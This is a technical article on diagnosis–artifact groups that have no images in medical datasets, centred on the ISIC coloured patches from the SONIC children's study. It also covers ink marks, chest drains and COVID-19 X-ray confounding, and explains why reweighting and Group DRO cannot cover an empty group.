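# Empty and near-empty artifact groups in dermoscopy and other medical image datasets

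## Skin lesion images, artifacts and the missing group

An empty group in a medical image dataset is a combination of diagnosis and image artifact that has no images. The best-known case comes from the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which researchers often use to train software to recognise skin cancer. In a widely used subset of the archive, nearly half of the benign lesions lie next to a coloured patch, a bright round or elliptical object on the skin, but no malignant lesion does. Software trained on these images can learn to treat the patch as a sign that a lesion is benign, and the subset has no images of malignant lesions beside patches to correct this error during training or reveal it during testing.

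### Dermoscopy and the classifier

Dermoscopy is the examination of the skin through a magnifier with its own light source. Normally, glare from the outermost layer of the skin hides what lies beneath it. A dermatoscope reduces the glare with polarised light or with a film of liquid under a transparent plate, so the doctor can see pigment networks and blood vessels in the layers below. Handheld instruments magnify about ten times, according to the review *Magnified Dermoscopy in Skin Cancer and Infectious Skin Diseases*, and one of their main uses is to rule out melanoma in a suspicious lesion. A camera on the instrument records images, and archives such as ISIC collect them.

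A benign-or-malignant classifier takes one of these images and returns a probability that the lesion is malignant. Each label covers several diagnoses. *Comparison of Deep Learning and Machine Learning Models and Frameworks* (2022) describes the seven in HAM10000, another dermoscopy collection. Melanoma and basal cell carcinoma are cancers, actinic keratosis can become cancer, and the rest, including ordinary moles, are benign. Some images in ISIC's records are labeled "indeterminate", and researchers who want only two classes usually drop them.

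The classifier is nearly always a standard network pretrained on everyday photographs. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, used VGG16, a 2014 image network, keeping its feature-extracting layers fixed and training only the final layers on skin lesions. Newer work uses different networks but a similar training method. The demonstration in *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, fine-tunes a ResNet-50 on skin images from ISIC's 2020 release.

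Turning a probability into a decision requires a threshold. Nauta and colleagues deliberately chose a low one, calling a lesion malignant at a probability of 0.4 or higher, because missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that the classifier calls malignant, and specificity is the share of benign lesions that it calls benign. Lowering the threshold can only raise sensitivity and reduce specificity. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* explains to clinicians that the ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate, which is one minus specificity. The area under that curve, the AUC, summarizes performance across all thresholds as the probability that a randomly chosen malignant image scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For comparison, the review *Imaging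 in Cutaneous Melanoma* cites clinical studies in which doctors who added dermoscopy to naked-eye examination went from a sensitivity of 70.5% to 82.6%, and from an AUC of 0.83 to 0.89.

### Artifacts and shortcuts

An artifact is something visible in an image that comes from how people took or handled the image, not from the disease. Skin images contain many artifacts. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which inspects what networks have learned, lists rulers, ink marks, dark corners, white reflections and blue or orange patches among the irrelevant features of ISIC images. It also lists hair and reddened skin, which can mislead a classifier just as well but are not artifacts in the sense used here because they belong to the patient. The X-ray examples in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025)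 include chest drains and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. A drain is a borderline case because it comes from the treatment.

Papers use different names for the same coloured patch in the same images. Nauta and colleagues call it a colour calibration chart, *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020) calls it a patch or a band-aid, and *Model Patching* (Goel, Gu and colleagues, 2020) calls it a bandage.

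A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but has no medical connection with it. An artifact such as a ruler is a shortcut if it appears mostly beside melanomas, because it then helps predict the diagnosis, but not if it appears equally often beside moles and melanomas. The benchmark study *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) notes that shortcuts are also called spurious correlations, confounders and "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was reading its questioner's posture. Some shortcuts are invisible to people, such as the traces that a particular make of scanner leaves in an image. The patch is easy to see, so researchers can sort the images by it and count them.

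### The ISIC counts

A group is the set of all images that share a diagnosis and an artifact status. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, form one group for every pair of a label and an attribute value, so two diagnoses and a patch that is either there or not give four groups. These are the numbers for the images that Nauta and colleagues downloaded:

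| | Without patch | With patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 10,325 | 8,973 | 19,298 |
| Malignant | 2,506 | 0 | 2,506 |
| Total | 12,831 | 8,973 | 21,804 |

If malignant lesions carried patches as often as benign ones do, about 1,165 malignant images would show them, so chance cannot explain why none do. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) noticed in the archive's records that the patches came from a single contributing collection (*No Subclass Left Behind*).

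Other papers give slightly different totals for essentially the same data. Rieger and colleagues, whose download code Nauta and colleagues reused, had 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant images. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) used the same code in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and retrieved 17,881 benign images, 8,349 of them with a patch, and 2,513 malignant ones. The splits in *Model Patching* add up to 10,122 benign images without a patch, 9,251 with one and 2,286 malignant images. Different download dates and filtering rules probably account for most of these differences. Between 46% and 48% of benign images have a patch in every paper that gives an exact figure, and no malignant image has one in any of the papers.

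Le and colleagues call malignant lesions with patches the "missing group", a good name because the combination is missing only from the data. A patch can lie next to a melanoma, and a clinic that put patches beside lesions before diagnosis would routinely produce such images.

The table also shows that the presence of a patch is more informative about malignancy than its absence. Every lesion with a patch is benign, while the probability of malignancy rises only from 11.5% in the whole dataset to 19.5% in images without a patch.

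### What ordinary training does with the patch

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It looks for the network f that makes the average loss over all n training images as small as possible:

R(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its diagnosis, and the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the network gives the true diagnosis a lower probability. Sorting the images by group turns the same average into

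R(f) = Σ_g (n_g/n) · L_g

where L_g is the average loss within group g and n_g the number of images in it. Each group therefore counts in proportion to its size. If a training set has the same proportions as the table, benign lesions without a patch make up 47% of the objective, benign lesions with one 41%, and malignant lesions without one 11%. Malignant lesions with a patch make up none of it.

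A network picks up the patch because the patch is easy to detect and, in this dataset, a certain sign of a benign lesion. Its colour is so unlike skin that when Rieger and colleagues ran a standard image segmentation algorithm, the patch usually came out as its own segment. Telling a mole from a melanoma is much harder because it depends on asymmetry, ragged borders, uneven colour and pigment patterns, which doctors without much practice in dermoscopy often misread. Detecting bright ellipses is enough to classify 8,973 images without a mistake. ERM uses only the loss, so it does not distinguish between a low loss that comes from the patch and one that comes from the lesion. No malignant image has a patch, so relying on the patch never increases the loss.

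The counts in the table show how well a classifier could do using the patch alone. A rule that calls every image malignant unless it contains a patch has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 46%. Its AUC is 0.73, because 46% of the benign images rank below every malignant one and the remaining 54% tie with them. That is a respectable score for a rule that ignores the lesion, so training on the ISIC data encourages a network to use the patch. But the rule cannot separate benign from malignant among the 12,831 images without a patch, where a network can reduce its loss further only by also learning something about lesions.

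### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy over all images can hide a failure in a small group. A classifier that called every lesion in the table benign would be right 88.5% of the time and would miss every cancer. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group, is meant to catch this. It is zero for this classifier. Goel and colleagues and Sohoni and colleagues call the same quantity robust accuracy. Le and colleagues define the worst group a little differently, as the one where the ERM model does worst, and use that group to compare all methods. Their figure for another method may therefore not be that method's lowest group accuracy.

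Worst-group accuracy can only cover groups that have test images. When Goel and colleagues split their ISIC download at random, the test set received 1,026 benign images without a patch, 895 benign images with one, and 239 malignant images without one. It received no malignant images with a patch because the download contained none. Worst-group accuracy on that test set is therefore the lowest of three group accuracies, and it could be excellent for a model that calls every melanoma beside a patch benign. Sensitivity and AUC cannot be computed for the images with a patch, because both require malignant cases. Nauta and colleagues report sensitivity for that subset as "n.a."

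### Near-empty, empty and fully confounded

Empty and nearly empty cells are different problems, and it matters how many of the four cells are empty. The comparison below includes the ISIC table, the training set of the Waterbirds benchmark, and the extreme case. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Its first class is landbirds, its second is waterbirds, and a water background takes the place of the artifact.

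| Dataset | First class, without | First class, with | Second class, without | Second class, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (near-empty group) | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 |
| ISIC (one empty group) | 10,325 | 8,973 | 2,506 | 0 |
| Fully confounded (two empty groups) | all | 0 | 0 | all |

A near-empty group has some training images, but too few to cover the range of cases the model will meet. In Waterbirds, for example, only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. No fixed number marks the boundary, and a group's share of the dataset is a poor guide to it. Blond men make up under 1% of the training images in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits that Sagawa and colleagues also used. That is a smaller share than waterbirds on land have in Waterbirds, but it amounts to 1,387 images, enough to show a good deal of variety. Researchers can still weight even a handful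 of real examples more heavily, copy them, or hold them back as a small test.

When one group is empty, as in ISIC, which has no malignant lesions with a patch, there are no images of that group to work with. The other three groups still hold a lot of information. Benign lesions occur both with and without a patch, so a researcher can hold the diagnosis fixed and study how the patch changes an image. Both diagnoses occur without a patch, so discarding the images with patches leaves a smaller but workable dataset of 10,325 benign and 2,506 malignant lesions.

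A dataset is fully confounded if, for example, every melanoma has a ruler beside it and no mole does. A network that detected only rulers would then make no errors in training. Discarding the images with rulers would discard all the melanomas, and no one could measure the ruler's effect by comparing melanomas with and without one, or moles with and without one. The images and their labels are not enough to distinguish a melanoma classifier from a ruler detector, so any method for separating the two needs other information, such as a person's markings of the ruler's pixels or images from another hospital. Several workarounds that can be applied to ISIC need either its two benign groups (with and without patches) or its two patch-free groups (benign and malignant), and a fully confounded dataset has no equivalent of either pair.

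## How medical image collections end up with empty groups

The coloured patches in the ISIC archive come from a study of moles in schoolchildren. The archive added more than 9,000 images from that study as a single block, all showing benign lesions, and got its melanoma images from other sources. Combining these collections unintentionally left the archive with no images of melanomas with patches. Other medical datasets have acquired gaps in the same way. Gaps also arise when a treatment is visible in the image, such as a chest drain in an X-ray, and when doctors draw on the skin mainly around lesions that worry them.

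### The study behind the patches

The Study of Nevi in Children, or SONIC, followed pupils in Framingham, Massachusetts, to find out how moles (nevi) appear, grow and fade during adolescence. *The Framingham School Nevus Study* (Oliveria, Geller and colleagues, 2004) describes a pilot with 52 pupils that began in December 2001. Massachusetts schools had to check pupils for scoliosis every year, so the researchers photographed the children's backs right after these checks. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Stability and Volatility of Melanocytic Nevi* (Scope, Dusza and colleagues, 2011) reports on the main study, which photographed 443 eleven-year-olds in 2004 and 366 of them again three years later. The researchers took dermoscopic images of up to four moles on each child's back, the largest and a random one from the upper back and the same from the lower back.

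The researchers placed colour-coded adhesive dots below the selected moles. The dots helped them find the same moles at the next visit and served as reference marks for checking colour and size in photographs of the whole back. The pilot had already used similar reference marks, and Oliveria and colleagues found that colour and magnification stayed consistent from image to image.

These dots are almost certainly the ISIC patches, because the description matches how the patches look, although Scope and colleagues do not discuss the archive. *Using Spatial Logic and Model Checking for Nevus Segmentation* (2020) detects the patches with hand-written rules for finding compact blue, red or green areas at the border of the image that cover no more than 40% of it. A small sticker can fill that much of a dermoscopic image because the image shows only a small area of skin. "Colour calibration chart"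 describes one use of the patches, but "band-aid" and "bandage" are misleading because the dots did not cover wounds.

The ISIC Archive lists "Moles in children" as a collection of 9,251 benign images, dated February 2015. If each mole had one image per visit, only about 2,000 dermoscopic images can come from the two rounds that Scope and colleagues describe, so most of the collection probably comes from later rounds. Scope explains in *Principles for Melanoma Diagnosis Learned From the Study of Nevi in Children* that the study eventually recruited pupils aged 11 to 14 and followed some of their moles until age 17.

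Reimers, Penzel and colleagues point out in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features* that images from one source receive consecutive numbers in the archive. More than 9,000 of the first 10,000 images are from SONIC, the children's study. They add in their supplement that, among those 10,000, every image with such a patch shows a benign mole from that study. This agrees with what Sohoni and colleagues noticed in the archive's records.

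The collection's size also helps explain why two papers report different numbers of images with a patch. Goel and colleagues report 9,251, exactly the number of images in SONIC, so they probably counted every SONIC image as having a patch. Nauta and colleagues, with nearly the same number of benign images, found 8,973. A couple of hundred SONIC images therefore seem to have no visible patch, and the label "with patch" in Goel and colleagues' experiments means "from SONIC".

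SONIC was a study of schoolchildren, so it was unlikely to supply images of malignant lesions with patches. Melanoma is rare at that age, and none of the children in the pilot had a mole that needed a dermatologist's attention. The archive's melanomas came from collections such as MSK-2, dated June 2015 in the ISIC Archive, which has 4,880 images of biopsied lesions, including more than 500 melanomas. Doctors collecting these images had no need for SONIC's coloured patches. Each collection suited its own purpose, and the link between patches and benign lesions arose only when researchers combined them to train a classifier.

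### What else comes with a patch

Hiding the patch would not solve the problem, because the SONIC patients with patches are young, and their moles also differ from those in the rest of the archive. Under a dermatoscope, some moles show a net of brown lines, the reticular pattern, and others show clusters of round spots, the globular pattern. Scope reports that at age 11, 34% of the back moles in SONIC were globular and 11% reticular, while among people in their thirties, 20% of moles on the trunk were globular and 61% reticular. A network could use these patterns to recognise a child's mole without seeing the patch. Unlike the patch, the patterns have some medical connection with the diagnosis, because melanoma is much less common in children.

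The SONIC images also share a photographic method. In the rounds that Scope and colleagues describe, the researchers photographed only backs, using one type of camera with a fixed lens and one model of dermoscopy attachment. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) note in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* that the archive as a whole combines images from many clinics and devices. Scale, colour and sharpness therefore probably differ between SONIC and the other collections.

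The position of a lesion can reveal that an image contained a patch, even after the patch is erased. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) trained a network on images in which a black box covered the lesion and an average background replaced everything else. The network still grouped together images that had originally contained patches. Bissoto and colleagues attribute this to the position of the content, which was in the left part of the frame. A photographer who includes a large patch has less room to centre the lesion.

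These accompanying cues make it hard to tell how much a classifier depends on the patch itself. Reimers and colleagues tested 23 classifier outputs from two successful approaches to ISIC's public competitions. An accurate classifier will give lower malignancy scores to images with patches even if it ignores the patches, simply because those lesions are benign. The researchers therefore held the true diagnosis fixed and asked whether the prediction still depended on the feature:

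X ⊥̸ Ŷ | Y

X is the feature (such as patch area), Ŷ is the prediction, Y is the true diagnosis, and ⊥̸ means "is not independent of". Three statistical tests were run for each feature, and the majority result was used. Patch area affected 22 of the 23 outputs, the patient's age affected 20, and the patient's sex affected 4.

The patch result, 22 out of 23, is less conclusive than it looks because the outputs are not independent. Fifteen come from variants of one training method, and the other eight are the class scores of a single group of networks. The researchers also tested patch area on the first 10,000 images of the archive, where patch area distinguishes SONIC children from other patients even among benign lesions. A network that responded to globular patterns or to the SONIC camera could produce the same dependence. The test therefore shows that predictions vary with something that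 accompanies the patch. To isolate the effect of the patch, researchers need to change it while leaving the rest of the image alone.

### Seven artifacts annotated by hand

Patches are one of several artifacts in dermoscopy. Bissoto and colleagues recorded by hand which of seven features, including hair, appeared in each of 2,594 images from ISIC's 2018 competition and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. They also trained a separate network to detect each feature, which gives an idea of how easily a diagnostic network could detect it. The table shows the AUC of these detectors on whole ISIC images, on ISIC images with 90% of the pixels blacked out, and on the Atlas after training on ISIC.

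| Feature | ISIC, whole image | ISIC, 90% hidden | Atlas, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 0.956 | 0.807 | 0.860 |
| Hair | 0.940 | 0.793 | 0.870 |
| Gel borders | 0.934 | 0.796 | none present |
| Gel bubbles | 0.853 | 0.713 | 0.795 |
| Rulers | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.703 |
| Ink marks | 0.978 | 0.814 | 0.757 |
| Coloured patches | 0.982 | 0.979 | none present |

In whole images, patches are as easy to detect as rulers. When a black box hides most of the image, they are far easier to detect than anything else, probably because they sit at the border, where a strip of bright colour remains visible.

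The Atlas contains no patches, so its benign and malignant patch groups are both empty. Researchers often test a classifier on images from another institution to see whether it relies on shortcuts. Testing an ISIC classifier on the Atlas can show how well it performs without patches as a cue, but not whether it would miss a melanoma beside a patch.

Bissoto and colleagues then compared the seven features with the diagnosis and found only modest correlations. They present the spread of each feature over benign and malignant lesions as a diagram of circles, with larger circles for more common combinations, and do not give counts. The modest correlations rule out a fully confounded dataset, where the correlation between artifact and diagnosis would be 1 or −1. They do not rule out an empty group. Suppose that a share p of all images has an artifact, a share q is malignant, and no malignant image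 has the artifact. The correlation between having the artifact and being malignant is then

φ = −√( pq / ((1 − p)(1 − q)) )

In the ISIC counts of Nauta and colleagues, 41.2% of images have a patch and 11.5% are malignant. The correlation between the two is only −0.30, even though no malignant image has a patch. The correlation is weaker still when the artifact is rarer. If 4% of images had a patch and 20% were malignant, an empty group would produce a correlation of −0.10, which many researchers would dismiss. A correlation or similar summary can therefore easily hide an empty or near-empty group that a table of counts would reliably show.

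Bissoto and colleagues suggest two ways a network could still exploit the data when each artifact is only weakly related to the diagnosis. It might combine many weak clues, or it might use traces of equipment and procedure that people cannot see. They consider the second more likely. Earlier work by the same group gives both explanations some support. In 2019 they covered each lesion with a black box that usually hid at least 70% of the image, then trained and tested a network on what remained. It reached an AUC of 0.71 on ISIC images, compared with 0.86 for a network given the whole images. The network could not have used the lesion's pigment pattern, which the box covered, although the position of the box may explain part of the result.

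### Ink on suspicious lesions

Doctors often mark where to cut with a purple surgical pen before they remove a lesion. They do this mostly for lesions that look suspicious, so ink is more likely beside a melanoma than beside an ordinary mole. The way archives establish diagnoses strengthens this link. In the 2020 release of ISIC, laboratory examination of tissue confirmed every malignant diagnosis, while a benign diagnosis could also rest on expert agreement or follow-up. Every malignant lesion had therefore been biopsied or removed, but many benign ones had not, so anything that accompanies a biopsy can become a sign of malignancy in such data.

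Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, measured how ink marks affect a commercial melanoma classifier. They compared images of the same 130 lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, with and without ink. Specificity fell from 84.1% without ink to 45.8% with it, or 41 more false alarms among the 107 moles. Sensitivity rose from 95.7% to 100% because the classifier detected one more of the 23 melanomas. The AUC fell only from 0.97 to 0.92 because the ink raised the scores of benign and malignant lesions alike. Most of the harm came from the higher scores pushing more moles over the classifier's fixed threshold.

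Comparing the same lesion with and without ink gives much better evidence of a shortcut than a correlation in a dataset does, because the lesion stays the same. The comparison was possible because anyone can draw beside a benign mole. A classifier that associates ink with cancer leads to unnecessary biopsies for healthy people, whereas one that associates the ISIC patches with health could miss a melanoma.

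Benign lesions with ink are usually scarce but rarely absent, because many lesions that doctors mark for removal turn out to be harmless. A collection of every lesion removed at a clinic, whatever the laboratory finds, would have more of them than one that combines melanomas from surgery with moles from routine checks.

### Chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax is a collection of air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often insert a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out, and the tube appears in every chest X-ray until they remove it. Kumar, Shrestha and colleagues (2023) use this as an example of how treatment creates a misleading correlation in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation*. Most images labeled pneumothorax in CXR-14, a public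 collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, show a drain.

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) measured the problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A radiologist examined the pneumothorax cases in the test set and found that about 80% had a chest drain. A standard network detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

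The network therefore does worst on pneumothorax patients without a drain, who would benefit most from an early warning because, unlike patients with a drain, they may not have been diagnosed yet. The overall figure does not show this because most of the cases it averages have been treated. Untreated cases still make up about a fifth of the pneumothorax cases, which was enough for Oakden-Rayner and colleagues to detect the failure by counting and comparing cases in the two groups, a comparison that the ISIC test set does not allow.

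The SONIC patches would stop predicting the diagnosis if a skin cancer clinic began to use the same stickers. The link between drains and pneumothorax is harder to remove because it comes from good medical care. Patients with a drain also tend to have repeated X-rays while doctors check that the lung is expanding, so collecting more images from the same hospital would mostly add more images with drains. To enlarge the smaller group, pneumothorax without a drain, researchers would have to look specifically for each patient's first X-ray, taken before treatment.

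### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

The clearest cases of near-total confounding come from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers who wanted to detect the disease in chest X-rays had few positive images, mostly from an online repository that gathered cases from publications and hospitals around the world. For negative images, many turned to large existing collections such as CXR-14. That collection appeared in 2017, two years before the first known cases of COVID-19, so it could not contain a single positive image. The groups in such a dataset look like this:

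| | Online COVID-19 repository | CXR-14 |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | all | 0 |
| No COVID-19 | few or none | nearly all |

The source takes the place of the artifact here, and it is visible in details such as the lettering on the film, the exposure, and the patient's posture. The repository also held some images of other lung infections, and a dataset that included them as negatives was almost fully confounded. Those images were so few that a network could still classify nearly every X-ray correctly by recognising its source.

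In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) showed that networks did much of this. They trained networks on data assembled in this way. The AUC was above 0.99 on held-out images from the same sources but only about 0.7 on images from other hospitals. Maps of the image regions that influenced the predictions often highlighted areas outside the lungs, such as the left and right markers. An AUC of 0.7 is still better than chance, so the networks may have learned something about the disease as well.

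The first of these tests could not have revealed the problem, however many images it included, because splitting a confounded dataset at random gives a test set with the same confounding. A network that recognises hospitals does equally well on the training and test sets. In ISIC, the images without a patch allow at least a partial check. The COVID-19 data had no comparable group, so the researchers could measure the shortcut only when they brought in images from elsewhere.

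### ISIC releases since 2024

The ISIC archive has grown considerably since researchers first counted its coloured patches, so it could now contain malignant lesions with a patch. The largest recent addition is the training set of the 2024 competition, which has 401,059 images according to the ISIC Archive, but these are unlikely to fill the empty group. ISIC describes them as crops of single lesions from whole-body photographs, similar in quality to close-up smartphone photos, so they differ from the SONIC images in much more than the patch.

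Several newer collections contain dermoscopic images of malignant lesions. DERM12345, from 2024, has 12,345 images from Türkiye. MILK10k, from 2025, pairs a close-up photograph with a dermoscopic image for 5,240 lesions. A trial in which patients monitored their own skin added 3,008 dermoscopic images in March 2026. In November 2026 the ISIC Archive also listed 39,171 images of lesions that doctors had chosen to watch over time, with at least two images of each lesion taken 84 or more days apart. Collections of this last kind are a natural place to look for coloured patches, since SONIC used its dots to find the same moles again. But none of the descriptions of these newer collections mentions coloured patches or includes a count by diagnosis, so the archive has no documented way to fill the gap in the older subset.

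MILK10k is the closest thing to a recent audit of artifacts. Its records include scores from a system called MONET for seven kinds of visible content, such as hair, gel and pen ink, but not patches. Researchers can compare these scores with the diagnoses to find scarce combinations of content and diagnosis before training a model. The scores are probabilities from software, so researchers would still need to check by eye any group that looks empty. The link between ink and malignancy should also be weaker in MILK10k than in most collections, because doctors biopsied or removed 95.7% of its lesions, including benign ones.

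The archive continues to receive collections with only one class. In December 2024 it added 4,879 dermoscopic images from a study of how to label skin tone. The study's organisers assume that every lesion is benign because a dermatologist had just examined the patient. In April 2026 it added a collection of 126 images, all of basal cell carcinoma. Anyone who merges collections like these for training should first check whether each has a distinctive visible artifact, because that artifact would appear with only one class, as the SONIC dots do.

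## Why reweighting and Group DRO cannot reach an empty group

The standard remedies for shortcuts change how much each group counts during training. In Waterbirds, for example, they give more weight to the waterbirds on land, because a network that relies on the background misclassifies them. The corresponding images in ISIC would be melanomas beside patches, which the dataset lacks.

### Reweighting

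Let r_g be a group's share of the training images and L_g its average loss. ERM minimises the sum of r_g · L_g over the groups. Reweighting multiplies each term by a chosen factor k_g:

R(f) = Σ_g k_g · r_g · L_g, with k_g = t_g / r_g

Here t_g is the target share, the share that the researcher wants the group to have. The training share cancels, so the network trains as if the groups had their target shares. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, use the factor 1/r_g, which makes all groups count equally. For the ISIC counts of Nauta and colleagues, a target of one quarter per group gives these factors:

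| Group | Training share | Target share | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without patch | 47.4% | 25% | 0.53 |
| Benign with patch | 41.2% | 25% | 0.61 |
| Malignant without patch | 11.5% | 25% | 2.18 |
| Malignant with patch | 0% | 25% | 25% / 0 (undefined) |

Replacing the undefined factor with a large number would not help, because it would be multiplied by a training share of zero, and a group without images has no average loss. In their 2019 paper on Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues reweight by drawing training images from every group with equal probability, but an empty group has no images to draw. DFR also fails, because it retrains a network's last layer on a balanced set with equal numbers of images from every group. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the smallest group determines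 how many images each group contributes to that set. If the smallest group is empty, the balanced set is empty too.

In practice, researchers drop the fourth group and balance the other three, which changes the factors to 0.70, 0.81 and 2.90. Training runs without an error message, and the resulting classifier is easy to mistake for one balanced over all four groups.

### Group DRO

Group DRO does not need target shares. It looks for the network whose worst group does as well as possible:

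minimise over f: max_g L_g

This objective is designed for future data that may mix the groups in unknown proportions. The loss on any mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the loss of the worst group. A low worst-group loss therefore guarantees a low loss on every mixture of the groups included in the maximum, but the guarantee does not cover a group that was left out.

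Training alternates between two updates. The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group, and the weights always add up to 1. It multiplies each weight by the exponential of the group's loss times a step size η, and then divides by the total:

q_g ← q_g · exp(η · L_g) / Σ_h q_h · exp(η · L_h)

Group DRO then takes an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss Σ_g q_g · L_g. Suppose the losses are 0.5 for benign lesions without a patch, 0.1 for benign lesions with one and 0.9 for malignant lesions without one. If all three weights start at one third and the step size η is 1, one update changes them to 0.32, 0.21 and 0.47. In practice η is much smaller, so the weights shift over many updates towards whichever group has the highest loss. Earlier versions picked the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. Their gradual version takes less than 5% longer than ordinary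 training.

An empty group has no loss to put in the exponent. If a program records the missing loss as zero, the group's weight shrinks. With four weights starting at one quarter and the same three losses, the empty group's weight falls from 0.25 to 0.16 in one update. If the program records a very high loss instead, nearly all the weight moves to a group with no images, and the gradient steps for the other groups shrink towards zero. An optional correction for small groups adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where the researcher chooses the constant C. This term also divides by zero when the group is empty.

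Other kinds of distributionally robust optimisation train a model for the worst case among all distributions within some distance of the training data, rather than among named groups. If this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ, the allowed distributions only reweight existing images, so a melanoma beside a patch still has probability zero. The Wasserstein distance also allows altered images, but covering the missing group would require a version that counts adding a patch to a melanoma as a small change, and choosing that version means deciding beforehand that the patch is irrelevant.

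Recent work has not removed the restriction. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) extends the approach to groups whose few images may not represent them, but these groups still contain images. Delzer and Bender state that Group DRO and DFR need samples from all groups, so they built their test datasets with at least a few images in every group, although some of the other methods they compared had originally been tested with one group empty.

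### What the weights do in a small model

A classifier with three adjustable numbers is enough to show what happens to the patch during training. Its malignancy logit, a score that can take any value, is

z = w·s + v·a + b

where s measures the evidence of malignancy in the lesion itself, a is 1 if the image has a patch and 0 if it does not, and training sets w, v and b. The probability of malignancy is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A classifier that ignored patches would have v = 0.

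With the usual log loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to z is p − y, where y is 1 for a malignant lesion and 0 for a benign one. The derivative with respect to v is therefore

∂ℓ/∂v = (p − y) · a

For an image without a patch, a is 0 and so is the derivative. Two of the three groups thus have no direct influence on v, whatever their weight. Every image with a patch is benign, so its derivative is simply p. If c is the total weight of the benign images with patches (factor times training share, or q_g in Group DRO) and p̄ their average predicted probability of malignancy, the derivative of the whole objective is

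∂R/∂v = c · p̄

The derivative with respect to v is positive whenever c is positive, so every gradient descent step lowers v. A malignant lesion with a patch would contribute the negative term p − 1, which would push v back up. The training set has no such image, so no choice of loss weights can add that term.

Suppose the lesion evidence in an image of a melanoma gives a logit of 2, and training has brought v to −5. The predicted probability of malignancy is 0.88 without a patch, but adding a patch lowers the logit to −3 and the probability to 0.05. At the threshold of 0.4 that Nauta and colleagues chose, the classifier would miss this melanoma when a patch is present and v is below about −2.4.

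The value of v keeps falling, ever more slowly as p̄ approaches zero, until training ends or a penalty on large parameters stops it. Suppose the penalty is 0.005·v², w and b are fixed, and every benign lesion with a patch has a logit of −2 before the patch is taken into account. With the ISIC share of 41% and no reweighting, v settles at −1.37. Halving the weight of these images gives −0.99, and cutting it to a tenth gives −0.36. Reweighting can therefore weaken the shortcut, but it provides no information about the correct value of v.

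If the weight on images with patches is exactly zero and there is no penalty, v keeps its starting value, as if those images had been deleted before training. A starting value of 0 would happen to give the right answer in this model, but a deep network has no separate parameter for the patch that a researcher could set to zero and leave there.

Giving malignant images more weight, a common way to make a classifier more sensitive, does not fix v either. It tends to raise b, which raises the scores of all images, including melanomas with patches. But it also raises p for benign images with patches, which pushes v down more strongly and cancels part of the gain.

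The shortcut also reduces what the model learns about lesions from images with patches. The derivative of the loss with respect to w is (p − y)·s, so an image hardly affects w when p is close to its true label. For a benign lesion with a logit of −1, p is 0.27 without the patch's contribution and 0.0025 once v has reached −5, which reduces the image's influence on w to about a hundredth of what it was. This could happen to nearly half of the benign images in ISIC.

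### Why Group DRO has no preference for the right answer

The small model also shows how Group DRO differs from fixed weights. Only the loss of the benign images with patches depends on v, so if another group has the highest loss, changing v leaves the maximum unchanged. If benign lesions with patches are no harder to recognise than those without, classifiers with v = 0 and v = −5 score equally on the Group DRO objective, although they give the melanoma in the example above probabilities of 0.88 and 0.05.

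The value of v that training produces depends on how fast v falls and how fast the patch group loses weight. Each step lowers v a little, while the patch group's weight shrinks relative to the worst group's. If the two groups' losses differ by 0.3 and the step size η is 0.01, the ratio between their weights falls to 5% of its starting value after 1,000 updates, and v hardly moves after that. The final value therefore depends on the step sizes, the starting point and the length of training, which are all unrelated to melanomas beside patches.

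Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, as it is in the small model, the Group DRO solution also minimises the average loss for some fixed weighting of the groups. This equivalence fails for deep networks. In their example with two data points, Group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting gives 1.0. Group DRO can therefore find networks that reweighting cannot, but each of its steps is still a weighted sum of gradients from the available images.

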